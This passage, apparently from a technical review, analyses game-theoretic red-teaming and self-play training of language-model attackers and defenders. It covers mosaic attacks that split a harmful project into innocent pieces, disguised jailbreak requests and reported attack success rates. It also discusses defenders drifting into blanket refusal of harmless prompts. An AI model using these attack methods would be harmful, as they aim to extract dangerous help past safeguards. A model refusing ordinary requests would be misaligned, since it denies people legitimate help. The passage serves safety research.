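The payoffs also depend on which prompts are labeled harmful. Self-RedTeam's judge labels the prompt after the attacker has rewritten it. If the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge calls it harmless, the defender loses points for refusing. *MAGIC* avoids this mistake by using the label of the original request, but if the attacker turns a harmful request into a truly harmless prompt, the defender loses points for answering it.

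Self-RedTeam discourages such changes of meaning by giving the attacker an extra reward when the label stays the same. That reward isn't zero-sum, because the defender doesn't lose what the attacker gains. Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as approximate constraints on the players' policies and argue that Theorem 1 then applies unchanged. But one of these constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless queries, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones. This fix works only if the text of a prompt is enough to tell whether it is harmful.

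### Attackers with goals of their own

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that zero-sum payoffs make the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which neither properly refuses a harmful request nor helpfully answers a harmless one. They expect training on such a game to miss the equilibrium and leave the defender fragile.

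The AdvGame system gives the attacker different goals. The attacker earns reward if the defender complies with a harmful request, or if it deflects a harmless one by offering safe information on a related subject instead of answering. Gibberish is a poor result for the attacker under either goal. To do well, the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, which is closer to what real jailbreaks do.

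The price is that the minimax theorem no longer applies, so the defender's equilibrium strategy no longer limits its losses against every possible attacker. It is only a best response to one attacker with one set of goals. Suppose a developer has two defenders, with these invented failure rates:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful request | 30% | 40% |
| Prompt that causes gibberish | 90% | 10% |

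An attacker that gets nothing from gibberish always sends disguised requests, so the developer's best response is Defender 1, and the equilibrium failure rate is 30%. But anyone who just wants to break the assistant can send gibberish and make Defender 1 fail 90% of the time. In the zero-sum version, the developer would use Defender 1 with probability 1/3 and Defender 2 with probability 2/3, which limits the failure rate to 36.7% under either attack. The AdvGame attacker is the better model of someone who wants harmful instructions, but a developer who trains against it gives up protection against people who want something else.

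The second step of Theorem 1 also fails, since a prompt that is bad for the defender no longer has to be good for the attacker. The double oracle loop no longer bounds the game's value, because the game has no single value, and linear programming no longer solves the restricted game in general. Exploitability is still zero at an equilibrium, but the defender can now do much better at one equilibrium than at another.

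### Why the order of moves matters

In the report's first payoff table, the defender needed a mixed strategy because it had to commit to a model before it saw the attack. A real defender reads the prompt first. If it could recognise the kind of attack, it could use Defence 1 against role-play and Defence 2 against encoded requests. The attacks would then succeed 10% and 30% of the time, respectively, instead of 50%, and the defender would not need to randomise.

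The same holds for individual answers. A random choice among several answers cannot have a higher average reward than the best of them. So a defender that can pick its answer to each prompt separately has no need to mix, and the most it can guarantee is

$$\max_{\pi_D}\min_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\;=\;\min_x\max_y\; r(x,y).$$

*MAGIC* uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it, and the attacker to choose its prompts knowing that the defender will do so. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, where the defender has to do well on average over the prompts that the attacker sends. *MAGIC* proves that if every prompt has a safe fallback worth at least zero, then every answer that a subgame-perfect defender might give is also worth at least zero. This follows because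 a best response uses only answers with the highest available reward, which cannot be lower than the fallback's.

This removes the problem of rare unsafe answers, as *MAGIC* notes when comparing its theorem with that of Liu and colleagues. It also rules out blanket refusal wherever a helpful answer earns more than a refusal. Because the proof doesn't use the attacker's payoff, the guarantee would still hold under AdvGame's rewards. The KL penalty used in training weakens the guarantee slightly. With the penalty, the ideal defender gives each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so an unsafe answer that the reference model might give becomes rare but remains possible.

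The equilibrium's safety guarantee is strong only because it assumes a defender that already gives the best possible answer to every prompt, which is close to assuming that the defender is safe. Training improves the defender only on the prompts it meets and on similar ones. After *MAGIC*'s training, one automated attack still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 55% of the time, down from 75%.

Mixtures and populations matter because real defenders don't fully meet the assumption. One reason is limited capacity. Each update to a network's weights changes its answers to many prompts, so training it to refuse role-play attacks may also make it refuse requests from novelists. If no single network is best on every prompt, the defender has to choose among whole networks, and a mixture of them can do better than any one alone, as in the earlier payoff tables.

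The other reason is that the defender can't observe intent. Suppose two people send exactly the same text, one out of curiosity and one as part of a crime, and the judge labels each correctly. Under Self-RedTeam's reward scheme above, a refusal earns 3 if the sender is malicious and 1 if not, while an answer earns −3 or 3. If the defender refuses with probability $q$, its expected reward is $6q-3$ against the malicious sender and $3-2q$ against the curious one. The attacker chooses which sender the defender faces, so the defender does best by making these expected rewards equal. That gives $q=3/4$ and an expected reward of 1.5 in both cases.

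So the defender has to randomize even though it reads the prompt before answering, and it helps the criminal one time in four. The average reward is positive, as Theorem 1 requires, and this time the attacker does send the prompt that gets unsafe answers.

Hidden intent also affects AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium when it includes a KL penalty. Their proof splits the defender's problem into a separate problem for each prompt, but their solution lets the defender's answer depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful. A deployed model sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless request can both be rewritten into the same text, the best answer depends on how often each is rewritten that way, which the attacker controls.

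### Conversations of many turns

A longer conversation may contain clues to intent, but it also lets the attacker split a harmful project into innocent pieces. For example, a persuasive letter, a description of a bank's house style and a bulk-mailing script are each ordinary requests that could be combined into a phishing campaign. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mosaic attack and extends the game to cover it.

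Their game lasts a fixed number of turns, $N$. The attacker has a malicious or benign objective that the defender never sees. In a malicious conversation, the defender's payoff is −1 if its answers taken together are harmful and 0 if they are not. Benign conversations are scored separately for helpfulness, from 0 to 1.

The first result concerns defenders that read only the current message. The same message can deserve an answer in a benign conversation and complete a mosaic attack in a malicious one. Such a defender can't tell the two conversations apart, so it answers with the same probability $p$ in both, and the attack succeeds with probability at least $p$. To always stop the attack, the defender must have $p=0$, which means it never answers the message in the benign conversation either.

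A longer window of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general. For any window shorter than the conversation, La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in their first message. By the last turn, that message has dropped out of the window, and the same argument applies. This result assumes that the window contains only the user's messages. If it also contained the defender's replies, the defender could use them to record information about earlier messages.

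Chat models normally read the whole conversation, so the result matters more for filters that check one message at a time and for conversations too long for the model's context window. It also matters when an attacker spreads requests over separate chats that the provider doesn't connect.

A defender doesn't have to remember the whole conversation, however. *Reflections and Fragments* proposes a "watchman", a running summary that the defender updates after each message. The summary must assign different states to any two histories if answering is dangerous in one and safe in the other. Answering is dangerous if it could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. The defender refuses in dangerous states and answers in safe ones. No attack succeeds against this defender, because it gave its last answer in a safe state and only refused after that, so the conversation cannot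 have ended in harm.

The defender is also helpful under two further conditions. Conversations that need a useful answer must be safe to answer, and benign conversations that share a state must have an answer that suits them all. The first condition excludes the case of the two people who send identical text for different reasons. If their whole conversations are the same, the defender cannot tell them apart, however much it remembers.

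Such a summary can be small. If a mosaic has $m$ pieces, the watchman needs to record which have appeared, which takes $m$ bits even though there are $2^m$ possible states. For 20 pieces, 20 bits cover about a million states. Recognising a completed mosaic may be much harder. If the only way to do so is to query a black box about one combination of remembered items at a time, the number of queries can double with each item. One query is enough if adding items never makes a harmful combination harmless, because the defender can then ask about all the items at once.

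Missed dangers also add up over a conversation. If a learned watchman wrongly clears a dangerous state with probability at most $\delta$, the chance that an attack succeeds within $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$. An error rate of 1% guarantees only that a 50-turn attack will fail at least half the time. But if the watchman wrongly blocks at most 1% of safe requests, the defender keeps at least 99% of its helpfulness however long the conversation runs, provided that helpfulness is a sum over turns.

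The longer game still has the degenerate equilibrium in which the defender always refuses. Proposition 6.1 of *Reflections and Fragments* assumes that refusing throughout a conversation never causes harm, and shows that always refusing is then optimal for the defender in the malicious game. In the one-turn game, always refusing was an equilibrium only if the attacker sent nothing but requests with no rewarding answer. In the longer game, it is an equilibrium with any attacker, because the payoff never rises above zero.

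La Malfa and colleagues respond by taking helpfulness out of the payoff and making safety a constraint. Among the defenders that never fail against any attacker, they look for the one with the highest helpfulness in its worst benign conversation. A defender that always refuses meets the constraint but scores zero on helpfulness, so it loses to any equally safe defender that is at all useful in every benign conversation. This ordering avoids having to choose weights for safety and helpfulness, but it is very strict. A model that samples its answers will rarely have a failure probability of exactly zero, so a developer would have to decide how high a probability to tolerate.

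The experiments trained on both harmless and malicious conversations, yet refusals of harmless prompts still rose. On a set of requests outside the training data, training cut attack success against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 15.4% to 7.3% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma 4 26B, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, with wide variation between checkpoints.

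A rough comparison with random refusal suggests how much of each model's gain came from telling attacks apart from harmless requests. If Gemma had refused an extra 10.5% of conversations at random, its attack success rate would have fallen to about 37.7%, most of the way to the 36.2% it reached. The same calculation for Qwen gives 14.6%, about twice the rate its trained defender achieved. Both models lowered the attacker's training payoff, but Gemma did so largely by refusing more conversations of every kind.

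## The first direct application: the Gamified Red Teaming Solver

Ma and colleagues released the Gamified Red Teaming Solver in 2023 and revised it in 2024. To their knowledge, nobody had approached attacks on language models through game theory before. It used small models that are now long out of date, so its success rates are only of historical interest. But it follows PSRO closely and comes with a convergence proof, so a reader can compare each part with the theory.

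### A game on two levels

Ma and colleagues call the contest the Red Teaming Game. At the lower level, each token a model writes in a message is a move, and the tokens written so far are the state. At the upper level, a whole message is one move, and the attacker and defender take turns for a fixed number of exchanges.

A judge scores each of the defender's replies. If the reply is harmful, the attacker gains $c$ and the defender loses $c$, with a larger $c$ for a worse reply. If it is safe, the defender gains $d$ and the attacker loses $d$. A neutral reply is worth nothing to either. The payoff of a dialogue with $p$ exchanges is the sum over its replies,

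$$U_{\text{attacker}}=\sum_{j=1}^{p}P_j=-\,U_{\text{defender}},$$

so the game is zero-sum.

At the lower level, reinforcement learning trains one model to write messages that score well. The upper level is a game tree, and standard methods for solving it would have to search the vocabulary at every token. The solver therefore replaces the tree with a table. Each row is a complete attacker model, each column is a complete defender model, and each cell is the average toxicity score of the dialogues between them.

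### One round of the solver

All the models started from the same 3-billion-parameter chat model, StableLM. The first defender was that model unchanged. The first attacker had extra training on hostile dialogues so that it would attack from the start. The judge was another copy with a scoring layer on top, trained on human judgments of which answers were safer. It marked a reply as harmful if the score was above zero.

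Each round follows the PSRO loop, first training a new attacker and then a new defender. The opening message of each dialogue comes from a set of human-written prompts, and the attacker writes the second and third. The oracle is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Training one best response took about 20,000 dialogues.

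Each new attacker starts from the first attacker's weights, not its predecessor's, and each new defender starts from the original chat model. New models therefore carry over nothing from earlier rounds, and only the pools keep the results of those rounds.

The solver also pays the attacker for being different. Ma and colleagues wanted to prevent mode collapse, and they give the example of an attacker trained against one fixed defender, which devoted 54.7% of its prompts to stealing and 23.1% to killing. Their best response maximises

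$$U(\pi,\sigma)+\tau\, f(\Pi\cup\{\pi\}),\qquad f(\Pi)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} D(\zeta_i,\zeta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the mixture of defenders, $\Pi$ is the pool of attackers, $\zeta_i$ is a vector that summarises the meaning of what attacker $i$ writes, and $D$ is a distance between two such vectors. The weight $\tau$ sets how much toxicity the attacker should give up to write something unlike the rest of the pool. The defender's training did not encourage variety in the same way, because its policy was mostly to refuse, and there is little variety in refusals.

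### What improved

The original defender gave harmful replies to 52% of the human-written opening prompts, and the last defender to 1%. Since those prompts came from the training set, this mostly measures resistance to a known list. The attackers' own messages were a harder test. In the later exchanges, the original attacker succeeded against the original defender 40% of the time and almost never against the last defender. The last attacker succeeded against the original defender 70% of the time and against the last defender about 10% of the time.

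Attack success rates that were high early in a dialogue tended to rise further, and low ones tended to fall, presumably because each model reads the earlier messages before writing its next one. Ma and colleagues also varied the number of exchanges from one to five while keeping total training constant. Training made the defender less helpful in every case, but three or more exchanges gave a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than one or two.

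To find out whether the pools helped, they took models trained in the usual way, against a single fixed opponent, and matched them against models from the solver:

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained against one attacker | −9.65 |
| From the solver | Trained against one attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against one defender | Original | +10.02 |
| Trained against one defender | From the solver | −6.90 |

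A model that does very well against the opponent it trained on can lose badly to a new one, in either role. This supports training against changing opponents, but it doesn't show that the pool or the meta-strategy was responsible, because the comparison has no models trained each round against only the latest opponent. Such models would also have faced changing opponents, without a payoff table.

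The attackers also worked on models they had not trained against, all from before 2025. In the third exchange with OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, the attacker from round 12 succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 19% for the attacker trained against one defender and 28% for the original attacker. Against Llama 2 70B, the figures were 13%, 3% and 0%. The attacker from round 5 did much less well, succeeding 34% of the time against OpenChat and 9% against Mistral 7B, where the original attacker reached 16%. Ma and colleagues picked the attackers from rounds 5 and 12 to show what the most aggressive members of the pool could do, so the results don't describe a typical member.

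The pool contained different kinds of attacker. When an automatic classifier sorted the prompts of five of them by topic, violence accounted for 26% of one attacker's prompts and between 1% and 6% of the others'. Some attackers used methods that were not in their training data, such as appending the start of a harmful answer to a question.

All the toxicity scores and success rates depend on a judge with obvious faults. It gave a severe toxicity score to an invented headline about a trade agreement, which a separate commercial detector did not flag. It also gave higher scores to a defender that opened by calling itself an AI language model and then refused. Ma and colleagues tried to filter out refusals with a list of phrases, but the defender refused in many ways that the list did not cover. In one published dialogue, the trained defender declines to talk about religion, although the attacker's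 message is harmless. The payoff does not reward useful answers, so a defender can still score well with the blanket refusal described in the previous section.

They also trained a second judge on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000. Its scores were more extreme, and training against it was less stable and produced much worse mode collapse. So attack diversity depends on the judge's quality as well as on the bonus.

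### What the exploitability figure measured

Ma and colleagues' main result is that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 points on the toxicity scale over 15 rounds. They take this as evidence that the models had come close to a Nash equilibrium.

According to the paper's supplement, the program gives equal weight to every model in each pool, has the stored models play each other, and uses the results to calculate how much each side would gain by switching to a better strategy. As described, the calculation doesn't train a new attacker or defender, so each side can switch only to models already in its pool. It therefore measures exploitability within the restricted game, which can be far lower than in the full game. In round 1 of the earlier example with three attacks and three defences, each pool held one strategy, so exploitability in the restricted game would have been zero, while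 in the full game it was 70 percentage points.

Equal weights can also make the figure fall when nothing is improving. Suppose the first round adds a better attacker and a better defender, and every later round adds exact copies of those two. The better attacker raises the toxicity score by $s$ against any defender, and the better defender lowers it by $d$ against any attacker. With $n$ models in each pool, the one weak model has a weight of $1/n$, so the attacker would gain $s/n$ by using only the better model, and the defender would gain $d/n$. The measured exploitability is

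$$\frac{s+d}{n}.$$

If this is 6.2 when each pool has two models, then $s+d=12.4$. After 15 rounds each pool has 16 models, so the value falls to $12.4/16\approx0.78$.

Fourteen rounds without any progress would therefore have produced almost exactly the reported fall. There probably was some progress, since the attacker from round 12 did much better than the one from round 5 on most of the outside models. But the exploitability figures alone don't show whether there was any. Using the equilibrium of the restricted game instead of equal weights would not have helped, because its exploitability within the pools is zero in every round by definition. A more informative test would have been to train a new attacker against the final mixture of defenders and report how much it gained.

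### The convergence proof

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that their solver converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. It relies on a result by Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*. Ordinary fictitious play requires exact best responses, while the generalised version tolerates some error. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, write the update as

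$$\pi_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\pi_t+\alpha_{t+1}\,(b_t+M_{t+1}).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is a player's average strategy so far, and $b_t$ is a response that comes within $\epsilon_t$ of the best payoff against the opponent's average strategy. The step size $\alpha_t$ sets how much the newest response counts, and $M_t$ is noise. The process converges in two-player zero-sum games if the errors $\epsilon_t$ shrink to zero, the noise averages out, and the step sizes shrink to zero but sum to infinity. Ordinary fictitious play has $\alpha_t=1/t$ and no error or noise.

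The diversity bonus is one source of error, because it rewards the attacker for choosing something other than its best response. If the bonus can vary by at most $F$ between attackers, the attacker loses at most $\tau F$ of its payoff by pursuing it, so $\epsilon_t\le\tau F$. The proof therefore needs $\tau$ to shrink to zero. The bonus defined above sums a new attacker's distances from all the stored ones, so $F$ also grows with the pool, and $\tau$ must shrink faster than one over the size of the pool.

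The solver probably did not meet these conditions in practice. Ma and colleagues describe $\tau$ as a tunable constant and list no schedule for reducing it in their training settings. There is also no reason to expect the other errors to shrink, since the oracle had roughly the same training budget in every round. The objective also included a KL penalty and a term that rewarded ordinary text prediction, both with fixed weights, so even a perfect optimiser would not have reached the best response.

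The proof also assumes a strategy that moves a little towards each new response, but in the main text the solver computes its meta-strategy by linear programming, which can change all the weights at once. This is double oracle, which would need a different proof. The supplement's equal weights would fit the proof better, because adding a $t$-th model to an equally weighted pool is the same as taking a step of size $1/t$, as in fictitious play. It is unclear which of the two rules the training runs used.

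Ma and colleagues credit their proof to Liu et al. (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In earlier work, Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that fictitious play with a diversity bonus converges in games with a known, finite list of strategies, where a program can search for the best response directly. When the strategies are neural networks, they prove only the much weaker result that each new policy enlarges the "gamescape", the range of payoffs that mixtures of the pool can produce. Bighashdel and colleagues report a later observation that diversity measures aimed at enlarging the gamescape have no clear connection to how well the pool approximates an equilibrium.

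Even if every condition held, the theorem would only describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds, and the solver ran for 15. Fictitious play converges slowly even with exact responses, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed.

### Is the game a spinning top?

The remaining argument for keeping a population depends on the structure of the game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are structured like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles of play and each is good against only some of the others.

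Cycles among strategies of middling skill can provably be enormous. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. A strategy can then use its first moves to identify itself, and go on to win or lose according to a table of results agreed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies, including a single cycle through all of them. In Go, $n$ is at least 1,000. However, nobody would play such strategies, and the proof doesn't establish that cycles become rarer near the highest skill levels.

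Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 programs for each of eight small board games, ranging from programs that tried to lose to strong ones, and computed each game's payoff table. They found the table's equilibrium, set aside the programs in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the remaining programs until none were left. The first and last clusters were small, and the middle ones were large. A ninth game, StarCraft II, had a similar profile.

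The shape matters for training because a pool needs enough different strategies to cover the cycles at its current level. If it contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a better cluster. In simulated training, small pools kept cycling without making progress, while pools above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies. Some artificial games behaved differently. No pool was large enough in a purely cyclic game, a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive one, and the clusters in Colonel Blotto kept growing as play improved.

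Ma and colleagues conclude that the Red Teaming Game is a spinning top because the variance and standard deviation of its payoffs rose and then fell during training. These are not two separate findings, since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. More importantly, variance measures how spread out the payoffs are, not whether the strategies form cycles. The example with identical copies has no cycles at all, because the better attacker is better against every defender. Yet the attackers contribute a variance of

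$$s^2\cdot\frac1n\Big(1-\frac1n\Big),$$

which is zero with one model, $0.25s^2$ with two and about $0.06s^2$ with 16. If the improvement takes several rounds instead of one, the peak comes later. Any run in which the models improve and then level off can produce this rise and fall.

Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the shape they found in their StarCraft data partly reflects the training method. The strategies came from a training run in which each new agent learned to beat the earlier ones, so the early agents looked as if they were trying to lose. The same warning applies here, because every model in the solver's pools has a similar history.

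The other results look more like a consistent ranking than a cycle. Ma and colleagues report that attack success was higher for later attackers and lower against later defenders. The four matches in the table above also fit a ranking in which solver-trained models are better than those trained against a single opponent, which are in turn better than the originals. Cycles may still exist among the 256 pairings of the final pools. Ma and colleagues could have used the clustering method to look for them, after scoring each side in both roles to make the game symmetric, but they report no such test.

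The payoffs also give the defender little need for a population. A single model that refuses every request gets a safe score whatever the attacker does, so the defender's strongest strategies may narrow to a single, very unhelpful one. The case for a population is stronger on the attacker's side, where different members attacked in different ways.

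## Training against only the latest opponent

Ma and colleagues stored every attacker and defender they trained, but many other systems keep no pool. They train each player against the other's current version, or one from a few steps earlier, which in double oracle terms puts all the weight on the newest opponent. This takes much less computing, and two of these systems cut attack success on a standard test by about 85%. But once an old attacker drops out of training, the training loop doesn't test whether its attacks have started working again.

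### Fine-tuning in rounds

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker and a defender in rounds, without reinforcement learning. In each round, the attacker writes new prompts aimed at the current defender, and the defender answers them. The method then uses feedback from reward models to select training data for both sides, according to the summary in *Transient Turn Injection* (2026). It uses rejection sampling, which means generating many outputs, discarding the low-scoring ones and fine-tuning on the rest. The next round starts from the updated models, and no earlier version returns as an opponent.

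After four rounds, the defender's rate of safety violations had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model, but by only 53.7% according to human evaluators. By the human count, about 46% of the original violations remained, three times the share by the reward model's count. The human figure is more reliable because reward models had also selected the training data. Ge and colleagues report that helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable throughout. The work dates from 2023 and is now mainly of interest as a simple version of the loop. *MART* left reinforcement learning for future work.

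The four systems below all train against only the latest opponent. Their papers date from 2026, but the models trained were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024, so the success rates are outdated. The comparisons between methods are more useful.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues have one network play both attacker and defender. It receives a plainly worded request, reasons about how to disguise it, and writes an attack. It then receives the attack and the defender's instructions, reasons again, and answers. Neither role sees the other's reasoning, and the judge ignores it. Each batch of exchanges updates the shared weights immediately, so both roles always face an up-to-date opponent.

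Because the two roles earn opposite rewards, the training algorithm compares each attack's reward with the average for attacks, and each answer's reward with the average for answers. If nearly all attacks are failing, another failed attack earns close to the average reward and has little effect on the weights. Liu and colleagues found that keeping the averages separate was critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

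Across nine tests with harmful requests, the average relative improvement was 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.7% for Qwen2.5-14B. The gains were smaller against X-Teaming, in which a planning model attacks over several turns. Its success rate against the 7B model fell only from 88% to 80%.

Playing the game also made the 14B model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues raised it to 38.1% by mixing in examples of the original model's answers, but this reversed some of the safety gain. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, was 74.2% for the original model, 27.2% after training without the extra examples, and 37.2% after training with them.

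Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. It used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, returning to disinformation campaigns even when it started from unrelated requests. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. Training against a defender that keeps changing can therefore reduce mode collapse without a pool of stored opponents or a diversity bonus. However, the classification had 35 tactics, so 4.6 is still a small part of what an attacker could try.

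The private reasoning seems to matter more for variety than for safety. A 14B version without it did about as well on most safety tests, but the attacks in self-play without reasoning were the least varied of all. On Llama 3.1 8B, the version without reasoning answered 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, while the full method answered 93.6%. The full method also included the extra conversational examples, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

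### How shared weights can work against themselves

La Malfa and colleagues argue that using one set of weights for both roles weakens the attacker. Their argument uses the one-turn game defined earlier, with prompt $x$, answer $y$ and defender's reward $r(x,y)$. A standard identity in reinforcement learning turns the gradient of an expected reward into an average that training can estimate from samples:

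$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Applying it to the defender's answers gives the direction that improves the defence. Applying it to the attacker's prompts, with the sign reversed, gives the direction that improves the attack:

$$g_D=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad g_A=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

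With shared weights, both directions apply to the same $\theta$, so the update is their sum:

$$g_D+g_A=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

Each gradient here must include only the terms from its own player's text. La Malfa and colleagues write the left side as the sum of the gradients of the two players' full objectives. Read literally, that sum is always zero, because with shared weights one objective is the negative of the other. Their right side is the self-play update, except for the KL penalty and the separate scaling of each role's rewards.

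When the defender resists an attack, the update makes its answer more likely and the prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, the update does the reverse. Whether these changes conflict depends on how far the two roles rely on the same weights. After a small step of size $\eta$, the defender's payoff against the old attacker and the attacker's payoff against the old defender change by about

$$\eta\big(\|g_D\|^2+g_D\cdot g_A\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \eta\big(\|g_A\|^2+g_D\cdot g_A\big).$$

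The first term in each expression is the progress the player would make with its own weights. Both expressions also contain $g_D\cdot g_A$, so sharing weights slows both players if this product is negative and helps both if it is positive. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their product is −0.6, each player makes only 40% of the progress it would have made with separate weights.

The algebra does not determine the product's sign in practice. La Malfa and colleagues infer a conflict from the trained models' performance, without measuring the product. Some indirect evidence supports them. Paulus and colleagues found that the standard Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, and *MAGIC* describes the same problem, which suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it a worse attacker. But the conflict can't be overwhelming, since Self-RedTeam cut attack success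 against that model from 23.7% to 9.4% on WildGuardTest, another set of disguised harmful requests.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues' alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, gives each role its own small set of weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. The attacker uses $W+U_AV_A^{\top}$ and the defender uses $W+U_DV_D^{\top}$. Only $g_A$ changes the attacker's correction and only $g_D$ changes the defender's, so the cross term disappears. The players still affect each other through the text they exchange. For the 7B model, rank-16 adapters increase the number of weights by about 1.1%.

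La Malfa and colleagues compared attackers by giving each one 100 harmful requests to disguise. GPT-5.4 judged whether the target had given substantive harmful help.

| Attacker | Success against the original Qwen2.5 | Success against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| Anchored Bipolicy, 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Self-RedTeam, 7B | 9% | 6% |
| Anchored Bipolicy, 7B | 24% | 18% |

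Most of the gap in the last column comes from the stronger attackers, since that column compares different attackers as well as different defenders. In the middle column, where the target is the same, the separate attackers already succeed two to three times as often. Relative to those figures, Self-RedTeam's defender cut its opponent's success rate by about half at 3B and a quarter at 7B, while the Anchored Bipolicy defender cut its opponent's by two thirds and one third. With only 100 requests per test, that difference is small, so the last column is weak evidence for La Malfa and colleagues' conclusion that the shared-weights defender is "markedly more permissive".

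The Anchored Bipolicy attacks were stronger at 3B partly because their attacker was better at the basic task. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, Self-RedTeam's shared-weights attacker often wrote an instruction to improve a prompt instead of the prompt itself. At 7B it wrote coherent attacks, but they were short and thinly disguised. The Anchored Bipolicy attacks were nearly three times as long and embedded the request in a detailed setting. They were also stronger, even though only 19% of them contained private reasoning, compared with 99% of Self-RedTeam's.

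On the standard safety tests, the defender's advantage shrinks as the model grows:

| Attack success | Self-RedTeam | Anchored Bipolicy |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 3B | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| HarmBench, 7B | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| HarmBench, 14B | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| WildJailbreak, 3B | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| WildJailbreak, 7B | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreak, 14B | 66.1% | 70.6% |

At 14B, Anchored Bipolicy stays ahead on two of the seven tests with harmful requests and falls behind on the other five. A larger network may have enough room to keep the roles apart by itself, which would make the cross term less important. Small adapters may also limit how much a large model can learn. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both whether the roles shared weights and whether training could change all the weights or only an adapter. A run with one adapter for both roles would have helped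 to separate them.

Adapters more clearly helped preserve general ability. Self-RedTeam lowered the 3B model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, whereas Anchored Bipolicy lowered it only to 73.8%.

### Learning from pairs

AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, uses two complete models and the swapped, non-zero-sum rewards described earlier. Its judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them.

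For each starting request, the attacker writes two disguised versions and the defender writes two answers to each. The judge picks the better answer to each version, and these choices train the defender. It then compares the two winning answers to decide which version was the better attack, and that choice trains the attacker. A version that changes the meaning of the request always loses to one that preserves it.

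The learning rule is direct preference optimisation (DPO). If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other one, the defender minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the defender comes to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the frozen reference model does. The attacker has the same loss for pairs of prompts.

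Because DPO can learn from text that another model wrote, AdvGame can generate its prompts and answers with slowly changing copies of the two models. Each copy's weights are a running average of its model's recent weights. Paulus and colleagues use a "decay rate" of 0.95. If this means that the old average keeps 95% of its weight at each step (their printed formula has it the other way round), a change in the model's weights takes about 14 steps to reach half strength in the copy. Each player therefore faces a blend of its opponent's recent versions, which is still a single opponent, unlike the collection of defenders in OpenAI's GPT-Red.

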